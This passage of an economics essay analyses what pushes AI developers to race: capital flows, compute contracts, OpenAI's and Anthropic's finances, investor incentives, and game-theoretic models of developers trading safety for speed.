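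Timcke's figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, and from press reports and published estimates. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025. The cost of training a leading model rose from about $5 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to about $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Timcke treats this as a steep rise in c/v and notes that developers were losing money while investors valued them at many times their revenue. He calls the figures "consistent with" Marx's theory but says they don't prove it.

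The valuations are less damning than they look. Timcke compares Anthropic's valuation of $61 billion in early 2025 with its revenue of $5 billion a year and sees a bet on distant profits. But he also reports that by mid-2026 revenue was running at $47 billion a year and the valuation had reached about $965 billion, so investors who made that bet did extremely well. High revenue isn't the same as profit, and the later price may still be too high, but growth on this scale is what we would expect on the ordinary reading. Timcke's argument also relies on signs in 2025 that models were plateauing, such as the cool reception of GPT-5, and progress since then has been much faster than he expected.

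Goodell Ugalde notes that from the start of 2023 to July 2025, the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 67%, while a version that weights every company equally rose 32%. In the first quarter of 2025, spending on information processing equipment added 0.9 percentage points to American economic growth, far above its long-run average. He contrasts these figures with reports that many businesses pilot AI but seldom get measurable gains. He thinks much corporate spending on AI is for prestige, which makes it similar to Baran and Sweezy's sales effort.

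These numbers show that investment is concentrated and that its benefits were slow to arrive, but not why investors chose AI. Someone who believes AI will transform the economy would also buy a few technology stocks and build data centers years before the gains appeared.

It may be impossible to distinguish the two readings by investors' motives. Marx wrote that capital goes abroad because it earns more there, even though it could still find some use at home. An investor with surplus capital also seeks the highest expected return. The disagreement is over whether AI became more attractive or the alternatives became worse, and settling it would require comparing returns inside and outside AI over time. Timcke comes closest to this comparison when he cites estimates by Michael Roberts and Esteban Maito that profit rates around the world have fallen over many decades. But a decline that began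 by 1950 can't by itself explain a surge in the 2020s, and at most explains why booms in one sector or another are so common.

Goodell Ugalde attributes the timing to American tariffs, which rose steeply in early 2025. He argues that they closed off foreign outlets and pushed money into AI at home. But tariffs on imports don't stop an American investor from building a factory abroad to supply foreign customers, and the AI boom began before the tariffs rose.

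Interest rates are a better test. If there were more capital than good places to invest it, companies should be able to borrow cheaply. By October 2026, however, interest rates were rising and the heads of Intel and Broadcom found capital scarce. This is not decisive, because interest rates also respond to inflation and government borrowing, but it looks more like competition for scarce funds than a surplus. The idea of surplus capital may fit Google and Meta better than the economy as a whole. Their older businesses bring in more money than the companies can readily reinvest in them, though both companies could pay the excess to shareholders.

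### If AI lowers labor income

AI could weaken demand even if there is no surplus of capital today. Goodell Ugalde describes a loop in which AI displaces workers, who then buy less. Firms outside AI then have less reason to expand, so their spare money goes into still more AI.

In the United States, employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn from production. Suppose employees spend 90 cents of each dollar they receive on consumption and everyone else spends 50 cents (both figures are invented). If AI moves $5 of every $100 of income from wages to profits, employees spend $4.50 less and owners spend $2.50 more, so consumption falls by $2. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion a year, that comes to $600 billion, more than Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent on capital projects in the first nine months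 of 2026.

If investment, exports or government spending rises by the same $2, total income stays at $100. If nothing makes up the $2, firms sell less and pay out less, and their workers and owners cut spending again. With these figures, income settles at about $94, of which employees get about $42 and everyone else about $52. Firms cut wages expecting to gain $5, but together they gain about $1.56.

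No single firm has a reason to prevent this. A company that replaces a worker saves the whole wage, while the loss of that worker's spending is spread across thousands of other businesses. This is another externality, and AI developers can easily ignore it because so many of their customers are businesses trying to save on wages.

The condition that protects profits in Okishio's theorem, wages that lag behind productivity, also makes it harder for firms to find enough buyers. In the corn example, constant wages raised the rate of profit but cut the workers' share of net output from 60% to 37.5%. Farmers can plant the corn they don't eat, but most firms have to sell their product before they can invest the proceeds, as Luxemburg insisted. If wages keep up with productivity, firms can find buyers, but the rate of profit may fall.

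Employees could still earn more with a smaller share of income, however. If AI doubled total income and labor's share fell from 50% to 40%, employees would have $80 for every $50 they have now. Central banks can lower interest rates to encourage spending, and governments can tax profits and pay the money out to households. The demand problem is most serious if wages fall quickly, before output has grown much or governments have responded.

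### What this implies for the pace of AI

If capital is plentiful, restraint by one developer accomplishes little, because its investors can fund a rival instead. Even a pact among all the existing developers would be under strain, because investors could fund a new company that had not signed it. This pressure adds to the one in the example of companies A and B, which considered only the two rivals.

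The same theories suggest that a slowdown will come suddenly. Investment holds up as long as investors expect others to keep investing. If one large buyer cancels its chip orders, its suppliers' profits fall. In AI, some of those suppliers are also shareholders in the developers, and they then have less to invest in the next round. Marx describes the result as a fight among "hostile brothers", in which each owner tries to push the losses onto somebody else. A developer in that position might cut prices and speed up development for a while, hoping that a competitor will run out of money first.

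Construction would probably slow before research does. A bankrupt company's chips still work, and its creditors may sell them cheaply. Marx thought this fall in equipment prices restores profits after a crisis and lets growth resume. A developer with cash reserves could come out of a crash with more computing power and fewer rivals. Timcke expects gradual consolidation, a sudden collapse in valuations, or the conversion of AI into something like a regulated utility, but doesn't say which is most likely. The timing of these outcomes doesn't depend on whether the models have become dangerous.

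Goodell Ugalde wants governments to attach conditions to cheap credit for AI and steer surplus capital into power grids, housing and public transport. If he is right about the cause of the boom, this could slow AI somewhat without any rule about AI, although better power grids would also make data centers easier to build. But if investors chose AI because they expect it to pay far better than anything else, few will move to housing for an ordinary return. They would leave when they lost confidence in AI or could no longer borrow.

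## How investors and long contracts push AI companies to grow

Much of the money invested in AI has gone into contracts that are hard to get out of. Investors buy shares in a developer, the developer commits to buying years of compute, and a cloud company builds data centers to supply it. The developer then needs enough revenue to pay for the compute, and it owes those payments on the original schedule even if it later decides to slow down.

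### OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's contracts

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Follow the CAPEX*. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

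OpenAI and Anthropic rent part of this capacity, and their finances look very different.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Value of the company, early December | $1.25 trillion (asking price) | $1.4 trillion |

In 2026, OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in, about 80% above its earlier forecast for the shortfall, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It expects a further shortfall of $40 billion in 2027, while revenue triples from $35 billion to about $105 billion. OpenAI is still trying to close a funding round that it has already scaled back to $20 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). That would cover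 less than six months of the 2026 shortfall. The revenue forecast is also uncertain. In October, OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

Anthropic needs less outside money for now. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times what it was a year earlier. Tully (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the business generated $3.93 billion in cash in those six months and spent only $482 million on equipment, because other companies build most of its data centers. Anthropic also reported an $80 billion loss for the period, but most of that came from revaluing notes that investors could convert into shares, which used no cash. By October, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of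 it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Anthropic's large obligations lie in the future. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion of compute commitments in its October prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Other totals differ because people count different contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found at least $475 billion for cloud services and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. On November 2, Anthropic gave a new total of $895.4 billion, which includes deals it signed in October (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

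Rijo describes the $895 billion as a bill for the next two decades. Spread evenly, it comes to about $45 billion a year over twenty years, or about $90 billion a year over ten. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. At its present size, the company could afford the slower schedule if its other costs stayed low, but it would have to grow to afford the faster one.

Customers have promised Anthropic much less than Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Under the seven largest contracts that Tully examined, Anthropic owes about $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Most of its customers pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. The company has been offering discounts to customers who sign for several years, which would narrow the gap somewhat.

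### What Anthropic tells investors about falling behind

Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that to pay for the compute, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." It also told investors to expect its growth rate to decline.

Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, says that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop" and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains the phrase as a future stage at which AI agents can build and train new models themselves, and acknowledges that such systems might make humans more likely to lose control. On November 2, Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" reach the level of AI-driven acceleration defined in its own safety policy, and on November 10 it announced that it had. If Mowshowitz is right about the plan, pacing would slow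 the research that investors are paying for. He also concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in on its own but won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does.

Investors can sue over a danger that a prospectus left out, so companies list nearly everything that could go wrong, and readers should not read too much into any single warning. Anthropic's list includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the possibility that no insurer could cover the damage from an AI disaster, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. People still bought the shares, and because shareholders can't lose more than the price of their shares, even an investor who believed every warning would have a financial reason to ignore damage beyond that.

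### The price of a six-month delay

Suppose a developer takes in $2 billion a month from its present model and would take in $4 billion from the next one. It planned to release the new model on January 1 and signed a contract for $3 billion of compute a month. Its other costs are half a billion a month. Shortly before the release, its safety team asks for six more months. These invented figures give the following results for the year, in billions of dollars:

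| | Release on January 1 | Release on July 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 48 | 36 |
| Compute | 36 | 36 |
| Other costs | 6 | 6 |
| Result | +6 | −6 |

The shortage of cash is worst at the end of June, when the company has lost 1.5 billion a month for six months and has to cover 9 billion. After the release it makes a profit of half a billion a month, so it needs a year and a half to recover the 9 billion, not counting interest. If a rival wins some of its customers in the meantime, and the new model brings in 3.5 billion a month instead of 4 billion, the company only breaks even each month and never recovers the earlier loss.

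The gap comes from the fixed contract. If the developer could halve its compute bill during the delay, its costs would fall to 2 a month, the same as its revenue. But compute on flexible terms is expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, at prices significantly above those in its multi-year contracts. It gave this as a main reason why an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. A developer that wants to be able to slow down has to pay for that flexibility every quarter, and the payment looks like inefficiency to investors.

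Savings make a delay easier. In October, Anthropic had enough cash to cover the 9 in this example many times over, so if it refuses to slow down alone, the reason can't be an immediate shortage of money. It may fear for its position several years from now, when more of the contracts come due. OpenAI is more like the company in the example because it has to raise money while it spends.

A compute contract also leaves the developer free to choose how it uses the chips. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on research and development, much of it for compute. A company could move chips from research to customers, as in Larsen and Dean's calculation, and pay its bills while research slowed, but only if customers wanted more of the existing model. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% from the first quarter to the second but 47%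 from the second to the third, and Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on models that compared badly with those of rivals. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter as demand for its recent models picked up, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. One quarter is weak evidence, and summer may be a slow season for business software, but a developer probably couldn't rely on an old model for revenue for long.

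### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of AI developers' funding comes from suppliers such as Amazon, Nvidia and Broadcom. A supplier can have reason to finance a customer even when other investors hesitate. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares in a developer, which spends the money on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. The chipmaker has its $10 billion back, reports a $6 billion profit on the sale and still owns the shares. If the developer goes bankrupt, the chipmaker has lost the $4 billion it spent on production, whereas an outside investor who paid the same for shares would have lost $10 billion.

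The chipmaker has that advantage only when it has chips to spare. If another customer would have paid 10 in cash for the same chips, the deal costs the chipmaker as much as it would cost anyone else. Supplier finance therefore costs the supplier least when other demand is weak, and it could keep data center construction going for a while after outside investors lose interest.

These deals let a developer expand before its revenue can pay for it. In February, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. A July presentation put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion, though the earlier figure may have covered fewer things. Yet OpenAI's projected cash burn through 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, explains that partners finance much of the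 construction. Those partners will want their money back as the capacity opens, and OpenAI's plan assumes that its revenue will grow almost tenfold by then, to $350 billion in 2030.

### Minsky on debt that must be refinanced

Borrowed money has to be repaid on set dates. In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), the American economist Hyman Minsky grouped borrowers by whether their income covers what they owe. For example, a company might borrow $100 billion for five years at 8% interest. If it earns at least $28 billion a year after running costs, it can pay $8 billion in interest and set aside $20 billion toward repayment. Minsky called this hedge finance. If it earns between $8 billion and $28 billion, it can pay the interest but needs a new loan when the old one falls due, which he called speculative finance. If it earns less than $8 billion, it has to borrow just to pay the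 interest. He called this Ponzi finance, after a famous swindler, though it need not involve fraud.

If a company owes 100 at 8% interest, earns 3 a year and borrows the rest of the interest, it owes 105 after one year and 129 after five. By then the yearly interest has grown from 8 to more than 10, so the company has to more than triple its earnings to stop the debt from rising. Lenders will renew the loan only if they believe it can do this, so the company can't choose to stay the same size, even if it has no competitors.

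Minsky also thought that prosperity makes lenders careless, so more borrowers come to depend on refinancing. A rise in interest rates can then ruin companies whose business hasn't changed. A company that earns $10 million a year can pay the interest on a $100 million loan at 8%, but not if it has to renew the loan at 12%.

By this classification Anthropic was safe in the first half of 2026, when it took in more cash than it spent. OpenAI relies on new money to cover its current expenses. But it raised much of that money by selling shares and never has to repay it, so its position is less fragile than Minsky's label suggests. Most young companies that build ahead of their revenue would belong in the same group, and some become very profitable. Long compute contracts are closer to debt, because the developer owes the payments whatever it earns. Both companies now plan to borrow as well, and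 Dina notes that OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes its loans expensive. Minsky's argument will therefore probably describe AI developers better in a few years than it does today.

### Investors who could gain from a slowdown

Lenders want a borrower to grow enough to repay them, but they have little to gain from a gamble. Suppose a developer is worth 100 and owes 80. A hurried release will leave it worth either 160 or 40, with equal chances. Shareholders own whatever remains after the debt, so their 20 becomes either 80 or nothing, an average of 40. The lenders' 80 either stays at 80 or falls to 40, an average of 60, so they have good reason to write limits into the loan. Those limits would protect the lenders' money, but they wouldn't stop a release that endangered the public while leaving the company able to pay.

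Shareholders of different companies also disagree about speed. Amodei published his call for slower development on Saturday, September 12, 2026, and stock markets next opened the following Monday. 郑 (2026) listed that day's closing prices in *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*. Nvidia fell 3.36%, losing $177 billion in value, and Broadcom, Micron and AMD each lost between 4% and 6%. ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, fell 7.25%. The Nasdaq index lost only 0.56%.

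Shares in some of the biggest buyers of chips rose. By mid-morning in New York, Alphabet had gained almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon had lost about 1.6%, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told her that if progress slows, the cloud companies can stop building data centers and collect the returns on those they have. He compared this to Amazon building fewer warehouses after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged.

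Suppose a cloud company takes in 100 a year, pays 40 in running costs and spends 50 on equipment, which leaves it 10. If it stops expanding and spends only 20 a year to replace old equipment, it keeps 40, four times as much. But its suppliers' sales to it fall by more than half, from 50 to 20, so a slowdown that helps the company can badly hurt its suppliers.

The gain depends on other buyers stopping too. If a rival keeps building and customers switch to it, the 100 in revenue starts to shrink. Luria thought that either everybody races or everybody slows down, and he doubted that the slowdown was real because no laboratory had announced a halt to training. Dan Ives, another analyst, expected other developers to use any pause to catch up, which would sustain demand for chips. He also noted that China was not slowing down. Roytburg adds that the Chinese developer Z.AI had raised $5 billion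 that weekend. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the choice between fast innovation and safety a false one. A week earlier, he had predicted that defending computer systems would become one of the main uses of AI, which would also sell chips.

One day's share prices can't settle this. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt had touched 5%, and investors expected another rate increase that week. Nvidia had already lost about 5% in the previous four trading days. The contrast between sellers and buyers is better evidence than the size of the fall, because expensive oil and higher interest rates don't explain why Meta and Microsoft rose. But the gains are based on morning prices, and Amazon doesn't fit the pattern neatly. It buys chips and also rents compute to Anthropic, but so does Google, whose shares rose.

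We also can't tell from the prices how likely investors thought a slowdown was. If they expected a real one to cut Nvidia's value by 34%, and the weekend's news made it 10 percentage points more likely, the shares would fall by about 3.4%. They would fall just as much if the news made a slowdown 34 points more likely and investors expected it to cut Nvidia's value by 10%. Share prices also reflect only what investors expect, so they don't show whether investors would vote for a slowdown.

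The cloud companies largely kept their spending plans, even though they seemed to have an interest in stopping. In July the four largest planned to spend $720 billion to $745 billion in 2026, and by the end of October they had lowered only the top of that range, by $5 billion.

### Does going public add to the pressure?

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. They closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, even though US stock indexes were at seven-month lows, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The sale raised $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), while Dina gives a figure above $100 billion. By early December the company's value had fallen from $1.5 trillion at listing to $1.4 trillion.

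The money reduces the pressure to grow, since Anthropic never has to repay it and can go longer without asking investors for more. Shareholders can't outvote the founders and the trust that control the company. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

A share price can still influence a company without any votes. Anthropic now has to publish its results every quarter, so anyone can see what a delay cost. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. The people who would have to carry out a slowdown can therefore check daily how it is affecting their savings. But an employee who has already sold some shares can better afford to object or resign.

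Public investors may also want profit sooner, which is different from wanting faster development. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts tension between shareholders' financial demands and the company's plans for innovation. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent four times as much on research and development as on serving its customers. Shareholders who insisted on profit now would in effect be asking for less research, although the cuts might well start with safety research, which brings in no revenue.

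Some of the new owners have a stake in more than one developer. In *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, Revell (2026) expects index funds and retirement plans to hold the shares eventually. A fund that owns 10% of both A and B from the earlier example would receive 1.0 if both companies pace, 0.6 if only one races and 0.2 if both race. A fund that owns a slice of the whole economy would also bear part of the harm to everyone else. Such a fund should prefer that both companies pace, but it would have almost no power to make Anthropic do so.

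Experience doesn't clearly favor either view. Google and Meta have been public for years and OpenAI is still private, and all three have spent as fast as they could. Listing may matter more for companies that haven't done it yet, because a company about to sell shares loses more from a bad quarter than one that has already sold them. OpenAI plans to list in 2027 and has told investors that its revenue will triple that year. Investors can compare its price with Anthropic's, and two of them told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below its $1.25 trillion asking price unless sentiment about AI improves.

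## Models in which rivals trade safety for speed

Companies A and B in the earlier example could only race or pace, but real developers can also choose how careful to be. They can test a model for two weeks or two months, and give safety research 5% or 20% of their compute. Researchers have built several mathematical models of how much safety a company will give up to beat its rivals. In these models, the amount depends on how far ahead the company is, how many rivals it has and what compute costs.

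### The highest score wins

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions affect the outcome only by changing how much pressure the winner is under.

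A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity" toward that rival. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. A company that expects the winner to take the whole market has an enmity close to 1, even if it doesn't hate its rivals.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, so it takes only as many more precautions than the second team as its lead allows:

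s₁ = s₂ + Δ

The second team could win by cutting its own safety a little further, and would then succeed with probability of about s₂. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s₁(1 − e). It stops cutting when the two are equal:

s₂ = s₁(1 − e)

Putting the second equation into the first gives e × s₁ = Δ, so the leader's safety is

s₁ = Δ/e

If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can afford complete safety, and s₁ is 1.

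| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Second team's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |

When enmity is 1, the second team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster, so it drops all precautions. The leader can then take only as many precautions as its lead allows. Halving the enmity improves the leader's safety as much as doubling its lead.

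The formula only partly supports the argument that a careful company should race so that it, and not a reckless one, is in front. A large lead does make the winner safer. But at enmity 1, a company that narrows the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the risk from 60% to 80%, however good its intentions, and the risk falls again only after it has overtaken its rival and pulled well ahead.

Companies could lower enmity by sharing the profits from winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models a race in which firms can pledge to donate much of any enormous profit, and finds that they make the pledge more often when the competition is more dangerous.

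### More rivals and more information

In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Safety can change a team's score by at most 1, so when μ is large, capability matters more than skimping on safety. With n teams, the best team's average lead over the second best is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as more teams join. If μ and enmity are both 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from a third to a sixth and raises the risk of disaster from 67% to 83%.

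More surprisingly, knowledge can also add danger. Armstrong and his co-authors compare teams that know everyone's capability with teams that know only their own, and with teams that don't even know their own because nobody can tell how hard the problem is. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
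| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Suppose two teams are both completely safe and neither knows which is ahead. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, an average loss of 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so the team stays safe. A team that knows it is 0.1 behind a fully safe leader, however, can be sure of winning if it cuts its safety by slightly more than 0.1.

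Extra teams can make the race safer, however, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

The result about information is less secure than the formula for the lead. Emery-Xu's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* finds that public information is usually safer than private information. Rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, and this benefit outweighs the harm from learning they are close, unless cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calculates that if every developer immediately published its discoveries, and not just its progress, they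 would all slow down because none could get ahead.

### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. Each round, a safe team spends 1 on precautions and advances one step, while an unsafe team spends nothing and advances 1.5 steps. The teams split a market worth 4 each round in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe team that is found out earns nothing that round. The first team to finish gets a prize of 10,000. A team that is unsafe throughout loses everything with probability p, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

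Teams in this model tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more, rather than working out their best strategy in advance. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then repeat their rival's last move.

If the race takes a safe team only 100 rounds, the prize matters far more than the market. Two safe teams split the prize and earn 50 each per round. Two unsafe teams also split it, but they finish in two thirds of the time, so each earns an average of 75 × (1 − p) per round, where 1 − p is the chance that they keep the prize. An unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth an average of 150 × (1 − p) per round.

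| Risk of disaster (p) | Each of two safe teams | Each of two unsafe teams | Unsafe team against a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

When the risk is 60%, the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma, like companies A and B, so a rule that enforces safety helps them. When it is 90%, they learn to be safe without a rule. When it is 20%, the extra speed is worth the risk to them, and a safety rule lowers each team's payoff by 10 per round.

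The dilemma exists when the risk, p, is between 33% and 78%. The lower limit is where 75(1 − p) equals 50. The upper limit assumes that a team meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often. It then averages 25 if it is safe and 112.5(1 − p) if it is unsafe, so safe teams do better when the risk is above 78%.

In a very long race, regulation can do harm for a different reason. Over a million rounds, the prize is worth almost nothing per round, so teams care mainly about what they earn from the market. If monitors catch half of all unsafe moves, two safe teams earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe teams earn 1.5(1 − p) each, where p is the risk. An unsafe team facing a safe one earns only 1.2(1 − p), while its rival earns 1.8. Teams therefore learn to be safe even when the risk is below 33%, although they would earn more if both were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring would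 raise welfare in such cases.

Welfare here means the teams' average earnings. In the main model, a disaster hurts only the team that causes it. An extension spreads the loss among the competitors, but neither version counts harm to people outside the race. In the 20% row of the table, two unsafe teams together earn 20 more per round than two safe ones. If their carelessness cost the public more than 20 per round on average, a safety rule would be worthwhile even in that case. The claim that regulation hurts at low risk therefore applies much better to failed products and ruined companies than to a catastrophe that harms everyone.

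A rule helps across a wider range of risks when there are more competitors. In a short race with many teams, one of them is likely to be unsafe and take the prize, so the others can't rely on restraint. Uneven competition has the opposite effect. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated networks in which a few teams compete with very many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe behavior became much rarer, and the researchers suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a small number of firms. However, their networks had at least 100 members, and frontier AI has only a handful of competitors.

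### Splitting up the industry and changing the price of compute

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. A government can influence how many companies compete and what they pay for chips.

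When the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects that reaching AGI would leave it worse off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the winner gains 10 if AGI succeeds, every firm loses 20 in a disaster, including those that stayed out, and the chance of disaster is 40% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that stays out while others race can expect −8, while one that joins with a one-in-three chance of winning can expect −6. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), and her co-author Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms in this position may sincerely ask for rules that bind everyone.

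The critical number also determines whether extra resources help. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are few firms, because each firm can do more safety work, but they add to the danger when there are many. The model therefore supports having fewer, better-funded developers, which is nearly the opposite of what competition authorities usually want.

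Other models differ on how the number of firms affects recklessness. Gan finds, like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that each developer races harder when there are more of them. But Polborn's earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), found that two competitors are enough to create the danger and that additional ones behave less recklessly. In its model, everyone is in danger once unsafe activity passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance. The case for mergers therefore depends on how a disaster would come about, which makes it weaker than the case for large leads or low enmity.

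Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens when compute becomes more expensive. Their companies buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance grows with the compute spent on it raised to the power β, and safety with its own compute raised to the power α. Better performance also makes a system harder to keep safe, which divides safety by performance raised to the power θ. If a company multiplies both kinds of compute by k, its safety changes by a factor of

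k^(α − θβ)

Suppose α and β are both ½ and θ is 2. A company that buys four times as much compute for both safety and performance doubles its performance. The extra safety work alone would double its safety, but the better performance divides safety by four, so safety falls by half. Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so odds of 4 to 1 would fall to 2 to 1, and the chance of disaster would rise from 20% to 33%. If θ were ½, the same purchase would multiply safety by about 1.4.

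Expensive compute therefore makes identical companies safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues think a strong conflict between performance and safety is more likely, but they don't measure θ for real AI systems. They solved the model for many combinations of numbers, which is weaker than a general proof.

They also consider a discount on compute for one company. If the discount is large enough, rivals can hardly compete, so the company can be almost perfectly safe. A moderate discount can backfire, even when it goes to a company that takes safety somewhat more seriously, because its rivals reduce safety to keep up. The supplier financing described earlier works somewhat like a discount on compute, but several developers get it at once, so it is unlikely to improve safety the way a large discount for one company could.

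### If safety does not slow a company down

All these models assume that precautions slow development. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of Armstrong's paper, a reader objected that developers may need safety to make their systems work at all. Jensen and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were fast but unsafe. In their model, this case corresponds to a low or negative θ.

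If the objection is right, several of the results fail:

- In Armstrong's model, every team would choose complete safety. The number of teams, their enmity and what they know would no longer matter.
- In Han's short race, unsafe teams would tie with safe ones and save only the cost of precautions. Safety would pay once the risk of disaster exceeded about 2%.
- In Jensen's model, expensive compute would make AI more dangerous, so a tax on chips would do harm.
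- Splitting up the industry would matter less, because resources spent on speed would no longer come at the expense of safety.

The objection is convincing for faults that customers notice, such as deleted files or invented figures, but less so for rare disasters and harm to people who are not customers. OpenAI's extra monitoring and its delay of Astra show that at least some precautions take time and money. The models are best read as describing those precautions, because they exaggerate the danger when applied to safety as a whole.

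Speed can also be harmful in itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that rapid development leaves society less time to adapt, even if every system works as intended. It also disputes that racing is in a developer's interest, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of Han's game for money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. If both chose the safe move, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose the unsafe move, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

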